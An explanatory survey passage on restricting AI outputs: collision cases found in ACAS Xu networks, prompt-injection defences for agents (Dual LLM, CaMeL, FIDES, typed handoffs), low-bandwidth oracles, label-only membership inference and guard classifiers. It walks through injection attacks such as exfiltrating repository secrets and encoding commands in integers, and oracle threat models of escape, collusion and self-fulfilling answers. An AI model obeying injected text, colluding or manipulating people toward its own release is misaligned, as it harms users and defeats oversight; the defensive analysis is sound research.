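Their method works backwards from collisions. It divides all possible collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million in the first attempt, and calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads from there to the collision. It repeats these steps until it runs out of possible earlier positions or reaches a legitimate starting point. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounds positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. When it finds a path to a collision,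 the researchers replay the encounter without rounding. If the collision disappears, they round more finely and try again.

The first attempt found real collisions within a minute. In one, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and an intruder approaches at 1,113 feet per second. The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keep advising it, but the two aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. "Clear of conflict" cannot serve the same purpose, because it could leave the aircraft free to manoeuvre in any direction. The five instructions therefore lack one that some encounters may need.

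In a second, more troubling encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slower aircraft from behind. The slower aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the two would not collide without the system. The system returns "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then calls for right turns for almost a minute. These turns steer the aircraft back in front of the intruder, until the two are 254 feet apart.

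Bak and Tran think a third collision was probably caused by the way the inputs represent direction. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can have an angle of either π or −π, so the number jumps from one extreme to the other when the intruder crosses that line, although the real direction barely changes. At this crossing, a few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

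Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude. When one was climbing or descending towards the other, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. Designers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few collisions of its own. The results therefore do not show that the system does more harm than good.

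### What the study could guarantee

The proof succeeded when Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found another collision at 964 feet per second.

This guarantee excludes most drones, because 1,000 feet per second is faster than an airliner's normal cruising speed. It applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so an operator who wanted its protection would have to install the rounding step. The study also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in half a second, so a collision could happen between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

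### Slow responses and faulty sensors

Real aircraft do not respond instantly. In the first of the collisions above, the gap shrinks by more than 1,100 feet every second, so a remote pilot who takes five seconds to begin the turn starts it almost 6,000 feet closer to the intruder. An autopilot may respond faster, but it still needs time to bank the aircraft.

Sensor error can change the advisory a network gives. Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to the inputs could do this at five points in one network's input space. At three points, no change up to 0.1, the largest size tested, altered the advisory. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it, but a change of 0.025 could not. These tests measure the network's tolerance for error at those five points only, and they do not cover what happens to the aircraft after a single advisory.

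Bak and Tran describe a closed-loop method, published by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer in 2019, that can account for pilot delay, inexact turns and sensor uncertainty. It produced safety guarantees for a simpler system, with fewer and smaller networks and both aircraft flying at fixed speeds of about 200 feet per second, but the analysis still took 227 hours of processor time. The full ACAS Xu design covers a much wider range of speeds, and Bak and Tran's study of it left out all three imperfections.

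Simulation can more easily include errors in sensing and control. In earlier tests with such errors, the probability of a near-collision was about one in 10,000, but such a figure cannot show how many near-collisions the errors caused and how many the networks would have caused anyway.

### Keeping part of the table

Engineers can keep the original table as a fallback so that they don't have to trust the networks everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) develops such a hybrid. Engineers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, a solver finds every advisory the network could give and compares these with the table's. The network handles the boxes where they are consistent, and the table handles the rest. In an earlier study of the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, the network took up more of the hybrid's memory than the retained part of the table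 did.

The check happens before the flight, so the system does not need to detect its own mistakes in the air. But the check shows only that the hybrid agrees with the table. If the table's instructions would lead to a collision, the hybrid's will too. The collisions Bak and Tran found may include such cases, especially the one in which the system turned as soon as it could.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table without a neural network, as a diagram of yes-or-no tests that share their repeated parts. Such a diagram can reproduce the table's entries exactly, so there is no trained network whose behavior between training points is uncertain. Engineers would still need to check whether following the instructions over time keeps the aircraft apart.

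### What is in service

When Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017, large commercial aircraft had to carry TCAS. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* describes ACAS Xu as still using large lookup tables for its decisions, with neural networks as one proposed way to shrink them. The 45 networks were an early prototype, which researchers use as a benchmark. The hybrid is also still a proposal, but it is closer to practical use because its developers have organised their evidence around AS6983, a forthcoming standard for machine learning in aviation.

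## AI agents that pass on only numbers and fixed choices

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, to carry out a user's request. Anyone can send an agent an email meant to mislead it, whereas nobody composes a retinal photograph or an aircraft's heading to mislead the software that reads it. A design for agents must therefore limit harm even when an attacker writes part of the input.

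### How a stranger's text can take over an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one string of text. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the software puts the email into the same string as the request, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material, and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

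Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent can read the project's files and post public comments. An attacker submits an ordinary-looking report about a failed build. In its footer, the attacker claims that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets, and tells the agent to open the file containing them and post the contents as a reply. The secrets become public if the model complies even once.

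Real products are vulnerable too. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack used an email containing instructions to retrieve employee details and submit them to a supposed compliance system, and it worked in half of the tests. Developers can train models to resist such instructions or add classifiers to detect them, but neither defence is guaranteed to stop the next attack.

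### Splitting the agent in two

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. It displays the summary to the user when the privileged model sends the command to do so. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions in the email never reach it.

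Willison allowed one exception, which was that the quarantined model could pass on a category from a fixed list if the controller checked that the answer was on it. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. But he expected the usual safeguard, asking the user to approve each action, to fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

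The pattern also has a security gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the privileged model sends the document there without seeing the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model, following its original plan, then sends the document to the attacker.

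CaMeL, a system DeepMind designed to close this gap, has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each action. Because Bob's address came from untrusted notes, the policy can require the user's approval before the email goes out. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks, and still performed comparably on the tasks.

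But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent requests for approval bring back the problem of users who click "OK" to everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows, and recommends a purpose-built language.

### When the next step depends on the text

Hiding untrusted text from the privileged model works well if the user's request already determines every step, but it fails if the next step depends on what is in that text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The privileged model needs some information about the emails to choose between adding an event and stopping.

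In FIDES, the quarantined model reads the emails and gives the privileged model only a Boolean, a value that can only be true or false. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a hidden variable, and the privileged model passes that variable to the calendar. FIDES also ranks types of data by how much information they can carry, with Booleans at the bottom, choices from a list above them and free text at the top. A policy can let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action but refuse untrusted text, because the Boolean limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

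Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by whether the agent's next step depended on what it read. It did in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on.

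With GPT-4o, the agent completed 52.5% of the banking tasks under FIDES and 98.8% without protection. Many of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies block. The tested version did not include constrained decoding, which would have forced answers into a permitted type, so the results provide little evidence of how well an agent works when only a Boolean or a fixed choice can be passed on.

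*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large collections of documents. To find this month's invoices, an agent gives each file to a separate quarantined model, which outputs only whether the file contains an invoice. The agent then emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause its own inclusion, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. The paper also suggests reducing each job applicant's résumé to scores or fixed fields, and a patient's account of their symptoms to a form with no open-ended answers.

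For a coding agent, the paper proposes a looser restriction. The quarantined model converts outside code into a formal description, in which each function name might be limited to 30 characters. A name such as "delete_all_files" would still fit, and the paper claims only that an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion.

### Four types that may cross

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turn Willison's exception into a general rule and test it. The quarantined model may send the privileged model only four types of data:

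- integers
- floating-point numbers, which can have decimal places
- Booleans
- choices from a fixed list that the designer has checked in advance

The designer can combine several of these values into a record, which the paper calls a handoff. The quarantined model can also store free text in a variable that the privileged model cannot read, as in Willison's pattern. Jacob and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built two versions of each of three agents, one with this protection and one without.

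The first agent shops in WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products. Customer reviews are the untrusted text. For each review, the quarantined model returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is. The privileged agent calculates the median of each score, notes the number of reviews and reads the rest of the product page directly.

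The second agent arranges a meeting by exchanging emails with another person. The quarantined model turns their messages into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The privileged agent compares the list with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or books the meeting. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar through a hidden variable.

The third agent repairs software. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of repair and a list of suspicious passages. For each passage, it gives the file number, the first and last line numbers, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planner that has not seen the report uses this information to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report chooses the best plan but returns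 only the plan's number. The privileged agent then makes the repair in a clean copy of the code.

| Agent | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Task success, unprotected | Task success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

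An attack on the shopping agent counted as successful if the agent visited the page of a product it would otherwise have chosen and then picked something else. An attack on the scheduling agent succeeded if the agent leaked private calendar entries in an email, and an attack on the bug fixer succeeded if the agent created a file that the attacker had asked for.

The protected agent had three more successful purchases in 500 shopping requests and one more successful meeting in 100 email conversations. These gains are too small to be evidence that the protection helps. The protected agent also fixed far fewer bugs, 81 of 180 compared with 123 for the unprotected agent.

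### Why only the bug fixer lost performance

Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the loss of context from bug reports, which often explain in words what the program should have done and may include an example of the failure. A scheduling agent, by contrast, can get almost everything it needs from an email as a list of time slots.

Suppose a bug report says that a monthly total should include sales made on the last day of the month. The handoff might contain "off-by-one bug", a file number and lines 40 to 52. The agent that receives this has the location and rough type of the mistake, but it has to work out which day is missing and whether anyone wanted it included. The list of 52 categories has no "other", so the quarantined agent must put an unusual bug in a category that may not fit.

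The paper calls 45.0% comparable to the 48.0% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, scored without protection. The comparison is rough because the older model's score comes from the full benchmark of 300 problems rather than the 180 used here, but it suggests that the protection cancels out most of the advantage of using a newer model.

The shopping test cannot show whether two integers preserve what a shopper would want to know from reviews. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. The store scores a purchase on whether the product has the requested features and price, so an agent that ignored the reviews could still get full marks.

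### A false answer in a permitted form

A score from 0 to 10 can be wrong even though it cannot contain an instruction. The quarantined model reads the attacker's text, which may include an instruction to return 10 for both support and relevance. A fake review full of praise could get the same scores without an injected instruction. Jacob and colleagues do not aim to prevent attacks that use misleading information, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

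Suppose two kettles both meet the user's requirements, and an agent buys the one with the higher median support score.

| | Support scores | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | 7, 8, 8 | 8 |
| Kettle B, honest reviews only | 3, 4, 9 | 4 |
| Kettle B with one fake review | 3, 4, 9, 10 | 6.5 |
| Kettle B with two fake reviews | 3, 4, 9, 10, 10 | 9 |

With two fake reviews, the agent buys kettle B, even though every value passed to the privileged model had a permitted type and that model worked as intended. The median makes this attack harder when a product has many reviews. If kettle B had 200 honest reviews and 120 of them scored below 8, its seller would need 41 fake ones to raise the median to 8. The agent also has the review count, so it can give less weight to a product with only a few reviews.

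The published tests did not include an attack of this kind. The researchers added an injection to one review of the product the agent was supposed to buy, claiming that the product was a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page. That command was aimed at an agent that could click on links, and a single altered score would usually have little effect on the median. The 0% result is good evidence that such commands do not get through, but it does not measure how easily someone could influence a purchase by manipulating the scores.

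How much harm a false answer can do depends on what the privileged agent may do with it. If the agent buys the wrong kettle, the buyer can usually return it. In the bug-fixing agent, a deliberately misleading report could get a correct line in a login check labelled "incorrect conditional logic". The privileged agent might then weaken the check while trying to repair it. Tests may miss this, so a programmer would have to notice it when reviewing the change.

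The invoice example has the same weakness. A false "yes" could cost money if the accounts department pays whatever it receives, and the person who approves payments is the one who can catch the error.

### Messages hidden in numbers

Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. They give no example, but an attacker could tell the quarantined model to return a long list of integers that encode a message. In the standard numerical code for letters, for instance, 68, 69, 76, 69, 84, 69 spells "DELETE". A capable privileged model might recognise the code and follow the message. A short list leaves too little room for a useful instruction.

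Even a short list can carry text if its integers can be any size. A single 200-digit integer can encode about 80 characters. The shopping agent avoids this problem because its scores stop at 10, and the bug fixer avoids it because its file numbers must match real files. But the paper's general rule permits any integer, so a designer who adopts it should also set a maximum for each number.

Text can also reach the privileged model by routes that the types do not cover. The shopping agent reads product descriptions directly, but on many real marketplaces sellers write them, so a dishonest seller could put an injection there instead of in a review. The scheduling agent hides the meeting description from the privileged model but then saves it in the user's calendar, which the same model reads when it arranges the next meeting. An injection in the description could take effect then, unless the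 software keeps treating the description as untrusted.

### Choosing what the agent needs to know

The designer has to decide in advance which facts the privileged model will need. For the bug fixer, Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bugs for development and needed considerable testing to settle on a format. They would like future work to automate this step.

Adding fields can recover some of the lost detail, but it also gives an attacker more values to falsify. For example, if the format includes a bug's location but not its symptoms, the designer could add a list of common symptoms, though some reports will still describe symptoms that are not on the list.

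For product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose the categories. This is safe only if the model proposes them before it reads any reviews, since otherwise an attacker could influence the list. The protected design also needs at least two agents, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. The bug fixer also uses a planner and a judge.

### Released software in 2026

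Microsoft released a version of FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. In the GitHub example, the framework labels the bug report as untrusted and by default shows the agent a variable in place of the text. A quarantined model without tools can summarise the report. The agent cannot change the project's files while untrusted text is in its context, and it cannot post a public comment after reading private material unless a person approves.

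These protections depend on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the framework treats it as trusted and public. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults.

The released version relies mainly on labels and hidden variables to keep untrusted text away from important actions, and it treats whatever the quarantined model returns as untrusted. A later Microsoft article, *Information-flow control*, describes experimental support for the same labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant. The article mentions constrained decoding, which would limit the model's output to numbers and fixed choices, as a future way to extract safe information from untrusted text.

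OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to connect the steps of an agent with fixed choices, fixed schemas and required field names, so that attackers have no free text in which to hide instructions. Only fixed choices are sure to remove free text, because a fixed schema with required field names can still include it.

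## An AI that may only pick from a short list of answers

Restricting outputs to numbers and fixed choices protects an agent from strangers who write part of its input. Some AI safety researchers have considered a harder case, in which the model itself is the threat because it is far more capable than its users and has goals that conflict with theirs. One proposal is to build such a system as an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle that can write freely might trick, bribe or blackmail someone into releasing it. They argue for a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick its answer from a short list, but they do not test the design on any system.

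### How the oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle with unlimited intelligence rather than estimating how capable a real one would be. They also assume that its goal makes escape worth more than any other outcome, and that at least one possible output, e, would eventually lead to its release. If such an oracle can output anything, it will find e and choose it.

The designer therefore gives the oracle a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} that does not contain e. Escape would still earn the highest reward, but the oracle cannot choose e, so it picks the item on L with the highest expected reward. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". The oracle's honesty does not matter, provided people are right about what each item can lead to.

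People can build the list by inspecting every item. Or they can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit every message shorter than K. The second method allows more general answers, but the paper gives no way to estimate K. A short message could also do harm if someone has already agreed to act on it.

The reward defines the question. Suppose L is a list of companies, and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They read the answer, act on it, wait a week and give the oracle a reward of

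R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the chosen company and r(o) is its final rank. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 101 companies, fifth place earns 0.96. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a capable enough oracle could work out what people want without an explicit formula. People could then ask for things they can recognise but not define.

### Why the reward covers only one answer

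An episode starts with a question and ends when the oracle receives its reward. The design works only if the oracle maximises the reward for its answer in that episode and gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

Suppose people plan to ask an oracle one question a week for ten weeks. In the first week, answer A would earn 0.9, and the oracle would then expect 0.5 in each of the other nine weeks. Answer B would earn only 0.6 but would change the world so that each later week earns 0.9. An episodic oracle picks A. An oracle that maximises its total reward picks B, because 0.6 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.7 is more than 0.9 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.4. This second oracle chooses answers for their long-term effects, and the most valuable of these is its own release. Every answer it gives may be on the approved list, just as every turn ACAS Xu advises before a collision is permitted.

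If an episode lasts a year and the oracle's reward depends on events during that time, the oracle has an incentive to influence them. Shorter episodes give it less opportunity to do so, but they also rule out questions that take longer to settle.

### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

Suppose people trust no message longer than 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, a full reply needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

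Each oracle's reply comes from the approved list L, but people read the two replies together. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs, written L × L, and checking the 32 items on L does not show that all of these pairs are safe. One pair might spell out the dangerous message e even though neither half has any effect alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two oracles could collude by each delivering half of it. Oracles as intelligent as the paper assumes might not need to communicate to do this, because each could predict the other's reply.

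The solution is to settle the first reward before asking the second question. If one of 1,024 components is faulty, and they are arranged in 32 cabinets of 32, one oracle can name the cabinet. An engineer confirms the answer, and the oracle receives its reward and shuts down. Only after that is a second oracle asked to name the component. The first oracle gains nothing if the two answers combine into something dangerous, because its episode is already over. This would not work for a ten-bit password that people can test only as a whole. Both rewards would still be undecided when people read the complete message, so both oracles would gain from an escape.

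### Harmless labels that reveal training data

Researchers have measured a similar weakness in ordinary classifiers. An organisation may train a classifier on private records and let outsiders query it. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients, where being in the data reveals that someone has cancer.

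Earlier attacks relied on confidence scores, which tend to be higher for records in the model's training data. Returning only the label hides those scores, but an attacker can still estimate whether a record was in the training data by altering it slightly, many times, and measuring how much change it takes to flip the label. Training records usually need more change because they lie further from the boundary between labels. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports the same pattern. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the confidence score depends only on the distance to this boundary, so measuring the distance recovers the hidden score.

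Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested attacks on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simplest attack in the table assumes that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly.

| Data | Simplest attack | Attack using confidence scores | Attack using repeated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
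| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |

They also tested MemGuard, a defence that disguises the confidence scores but doesn't change the labels. On the hospital records, it reduced the confidence attack to 50.0% but had no effect on the label attack. In another test, on CIFAR-10, the label attack matched the best confidence attack with about 2,500 queries per photograph, at a cost of roughly $0.25. Limiting queries would probably not help much, since an attacker can open several accounts.

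These conditions favoured the attacker. The accuracy of the simplest attack is ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2. Its 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 therefore implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new photographs, and few organisations would deploy a model with such a large gap.

Later attacks need fewer queries. *LoMime* (2026) uses labels to build a copy of the target model and then attacks the copy, which requires no further queries to the original. The attack in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* is also designed to be harder to notice. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) needs only one query. The attacker trains several models on similar data, then uses them to alter a photograph just enough to fool a model that wasn't trained on the original. If the target model still labels the altered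 photograph correctly, the original was probably in its training data. On CIFAR-10, this reached a precision of 96.2%, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier label-only attack, which used about 6,000 queries. These percentages are the highest precision each attack achieved while finding more than 1% of the training photographs, so an attack could score well and still miss most of them.

A single label can reveal whether a record was in the training data, because membership is only one bit of information and the attacker has chosen an input whose label depends on it. Limiting each answer to log₂|Y| bits, where Y is the set of possible labels, stops one answer from revealing a password but does not protect membership.

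The risk to real people may be smaller than these results suggest. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that an attack is a genuine threat only if it works on a competitive model that performs about as well on new data as on its training data. They also require a precision of at least 95% when only 10% of the candidates are in the training data. If the 96.2% came from a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, it would fall to about 74% when only 10% are members. None of the attacks they reviewed met all their conditions. But their standard is near-certainty, and an employer or insurer could treat someone badly because of a 74% chance that the person's data was in the training set.

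The defences that worked for Choquette-Choo and colleagues change how the classifier is trained. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helped. Both made the classifier considerably less accurate, but the loss was small when the researchers combined differential privacy with a model already trained on other data.

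### Answers that make themselves true

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they know whether it is correct, so the answer can influence the outcome it predicts. Investors who trust the oracle may buy a stock it names and push up the price. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to use its answers to make events more predictable.

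A simulation in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper includes a simple version of this effect. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle forecasts. If the company would have earned 6 without a forecast, forecasting 6 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. Forecasting 10.5 leads to a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the forecast is right. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore forecast 10.5 and raise the company's profit by 75%.

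The simulation tested another of their designs, the counterfactual oracle. It receives a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine hides its answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened. The oracle learned to forecast what the company would earn if nobody saw a forecast, which in this case was 6.

A low-bandwidth oracle has no such protection, so people have to choose its questions carefully. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question top answer preserving if announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. The list must include a blank answer, ∅, and the condition is

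argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), taken over every o′ in L.

The left side is the answer that would have the highest expected reward if the oracle said nothing, and the right side is the answer that has the highest expected reward when the oracle gives it.

For example, suppose that without an announcement stock A would rise by 5%, B by 4% and C by 1%, and that any stock the oracle names gains the same number of extra percentage points.

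| Effect of naming a stock | Stocks that would finish first if named | Top answer preserving? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | A | Yes |
| 2 points | A or B | No |
| 5 points | A, B or C | No |

In the last row, the oracle earns the full reward whatever it answers, so investors learn nothing about the companies from its answer. If several answers earn the same reward, the reward does not stop the oracle from choosing the most harmful one.

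Questions about settled facts usually pass, such as which of 20 bridges has a cracked support. So do questions about events that people cannot influence, such as where a storm will land. A question can also pass if announcing the answer has some effect, as long as the best answer stays the same. Questions are worst when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, finds a similar problem with oracles that report probabilities. Several reports may each be accurate once people have reacted to them. A forecast that a bank has a 2% chance of failing may reassure its customers, while a forecast of 95% may cause them to withdraw their money. Either forecast could be accurate, so an oracle that must give one number effectively determines whether the bank survives. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values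 instead.

### Questions people proposed in 2019

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. His own example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, and people pick a second team at random and fund both for a year. The oracle gets its reward if they judge that its team did better. The random team gives the judges something to compare with. The judges should not know which team the oracle chose, or the oracle's reputation may influence their verdict.

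*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that two people shared the prize for the best low-bandwidth question. One winner, William_S, proposed using the oracle to criticise plans. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they spend equal time on that one and another chosen at random. The oracle is rewarded if its choice proves more useful. This suits the design because a flaw in a plan exists whether or not anyone mentions it, and a bad answer mostly wastes time.

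The other winner, Wei_Dai, suggested asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. It would return a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. This answer format gives much weaker protection. Dividing the world's land into squares ten metres wide gives about 1.5 trillion locations, or 40 bits, and nobody could inspect them all. A false answer would also lead the police to search an innocent person's home.

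### Objections to the short list

Someone has to write the list, so the oracle cannot suggest a treatment or a theory that nobody has thought of. The design is most useful when options are easy to list but hard to compare, as with research proposals. Permitting all messages below a certain length would let the oracle suggest new ideas, but then nobody checks what each message might mean.

A shorter list also makes the answers less useful. Armstrong acknowledges in the contest announcement that people can no longer ask whatever they like or discuss what a question means. They can recover some detail by asking several smaller questions, but this can be slow. If each question takes a year to settle and each answer carries 5 bits, a 20-bit answer takes four years.

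An approved answer can still be harmful in ways that are hard to see. In one contest entry, the oracle recommends a course of action from a list written by people, and judges later score the results. A commenter objected that if a hostile AI were about to emerge and would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle would steer people away from any action that could stop that AI. The recommendation might still look sensible. To check a list properly, people therefore have to consider what following each answer would prevent as well as what it would cause.

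People might feel safe letting an AI choose from a list if they would be willing to pick from it at random, but an untrustworthy AI is more dangerous than a random choice. If one item in 1,000 leads to disaster, a random pick has a 0.1% chance of selecting it, while a hostile AI that recognises the item can choose it every time.

The episodic assumption may be the weakest part of the proposal. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle whose goal is the reward for its current answer. Developers can reward each answer separately during training, but that does not guarantee that the trained system will have this goal. In the contest discussion, another commenter called it a "doomed game" to argue from what would get the most reward, and wanted arguments about which systems training would produce. A system with a longer-term goal could coordinate its answers across many episodes, and shutting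 it down after each one would not help if the next copy had the same goal. The list would still limit each answer, but nobody would have checked the sequences of answers.

### Predictors that may decline to answer

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this weakness by trying to train a system that does not develop goals of its own. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate established facts from claims, so a statement in an article that a drug works counts as evidence that someone made that claim. Training compares the Predictor's estimates with a fixed set of data and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use those estimates.

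Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software returns "noprediction" if releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by more than a threshold α. Unlike Chow's rule, which declines when an answer is likely to be wrong, this rule can withhold an answer that is certainly right.

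The choice of scale strongly affects which answers the software withholds. With natural logarithms and α = 1, it withholds an answer that would raise the risk of harm from 1% to 3%, an increase of about 1.12 in log-odds. It releases one that would raise the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of about 0.41. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed might want the opposite, because the first answer adds 2 percentage points of risk and the second adds 10.

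The same Predictor supplies the harm estimates, so a dangerous one could get past the check by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause the kinds of harm they consider, it would need to do so consistently across many questions, and that few possible Predictors behave this way. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that, before training begins, are dangerous at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C should both be small, mainly because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

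One objection is that training might still produce a hidden goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous goal would have to show up either in the Predictor's written explanations or as a coordinated pattern of errors, which their bound covers. They concede that the Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that they have not fully solved how to find out what such a system knows.

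Their proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors interacting, so it does not resolve the collusion problem that Armstrong and O'Rourke raised. For self-fulfilling predictions, the surrounding software chooses among the consistent answers using rules that people can audit. This moves the decision out of the trained model, but someone still has to write the rules. They also have to decide what happens after "noprediction", because a user who needs an answer may ask a less cautious system.

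## Allow-or-block classifiers that guard language models

The software around Bengio and colleagues' Predictor decides whether to release each answer. Companies that sell access to language models already use a similar check, called a guard classifier. This is a separate model that reads the user's prompt, the language model's reply or both, and returns only "allow" or "block".

Neither "allow" nor "block" can hurt anyone by itself, but after an "allow", the surrounding software sends the user whatever the language model has written, which can be anything. The worst possible outcome is therefore the same with or without the guard, which only makes it less likely. The guard's value depends on its error rates. After a false negative, the user may receive instructions for a weapon, and after a false positive, a chemist or student with a legitimate question is turned away.

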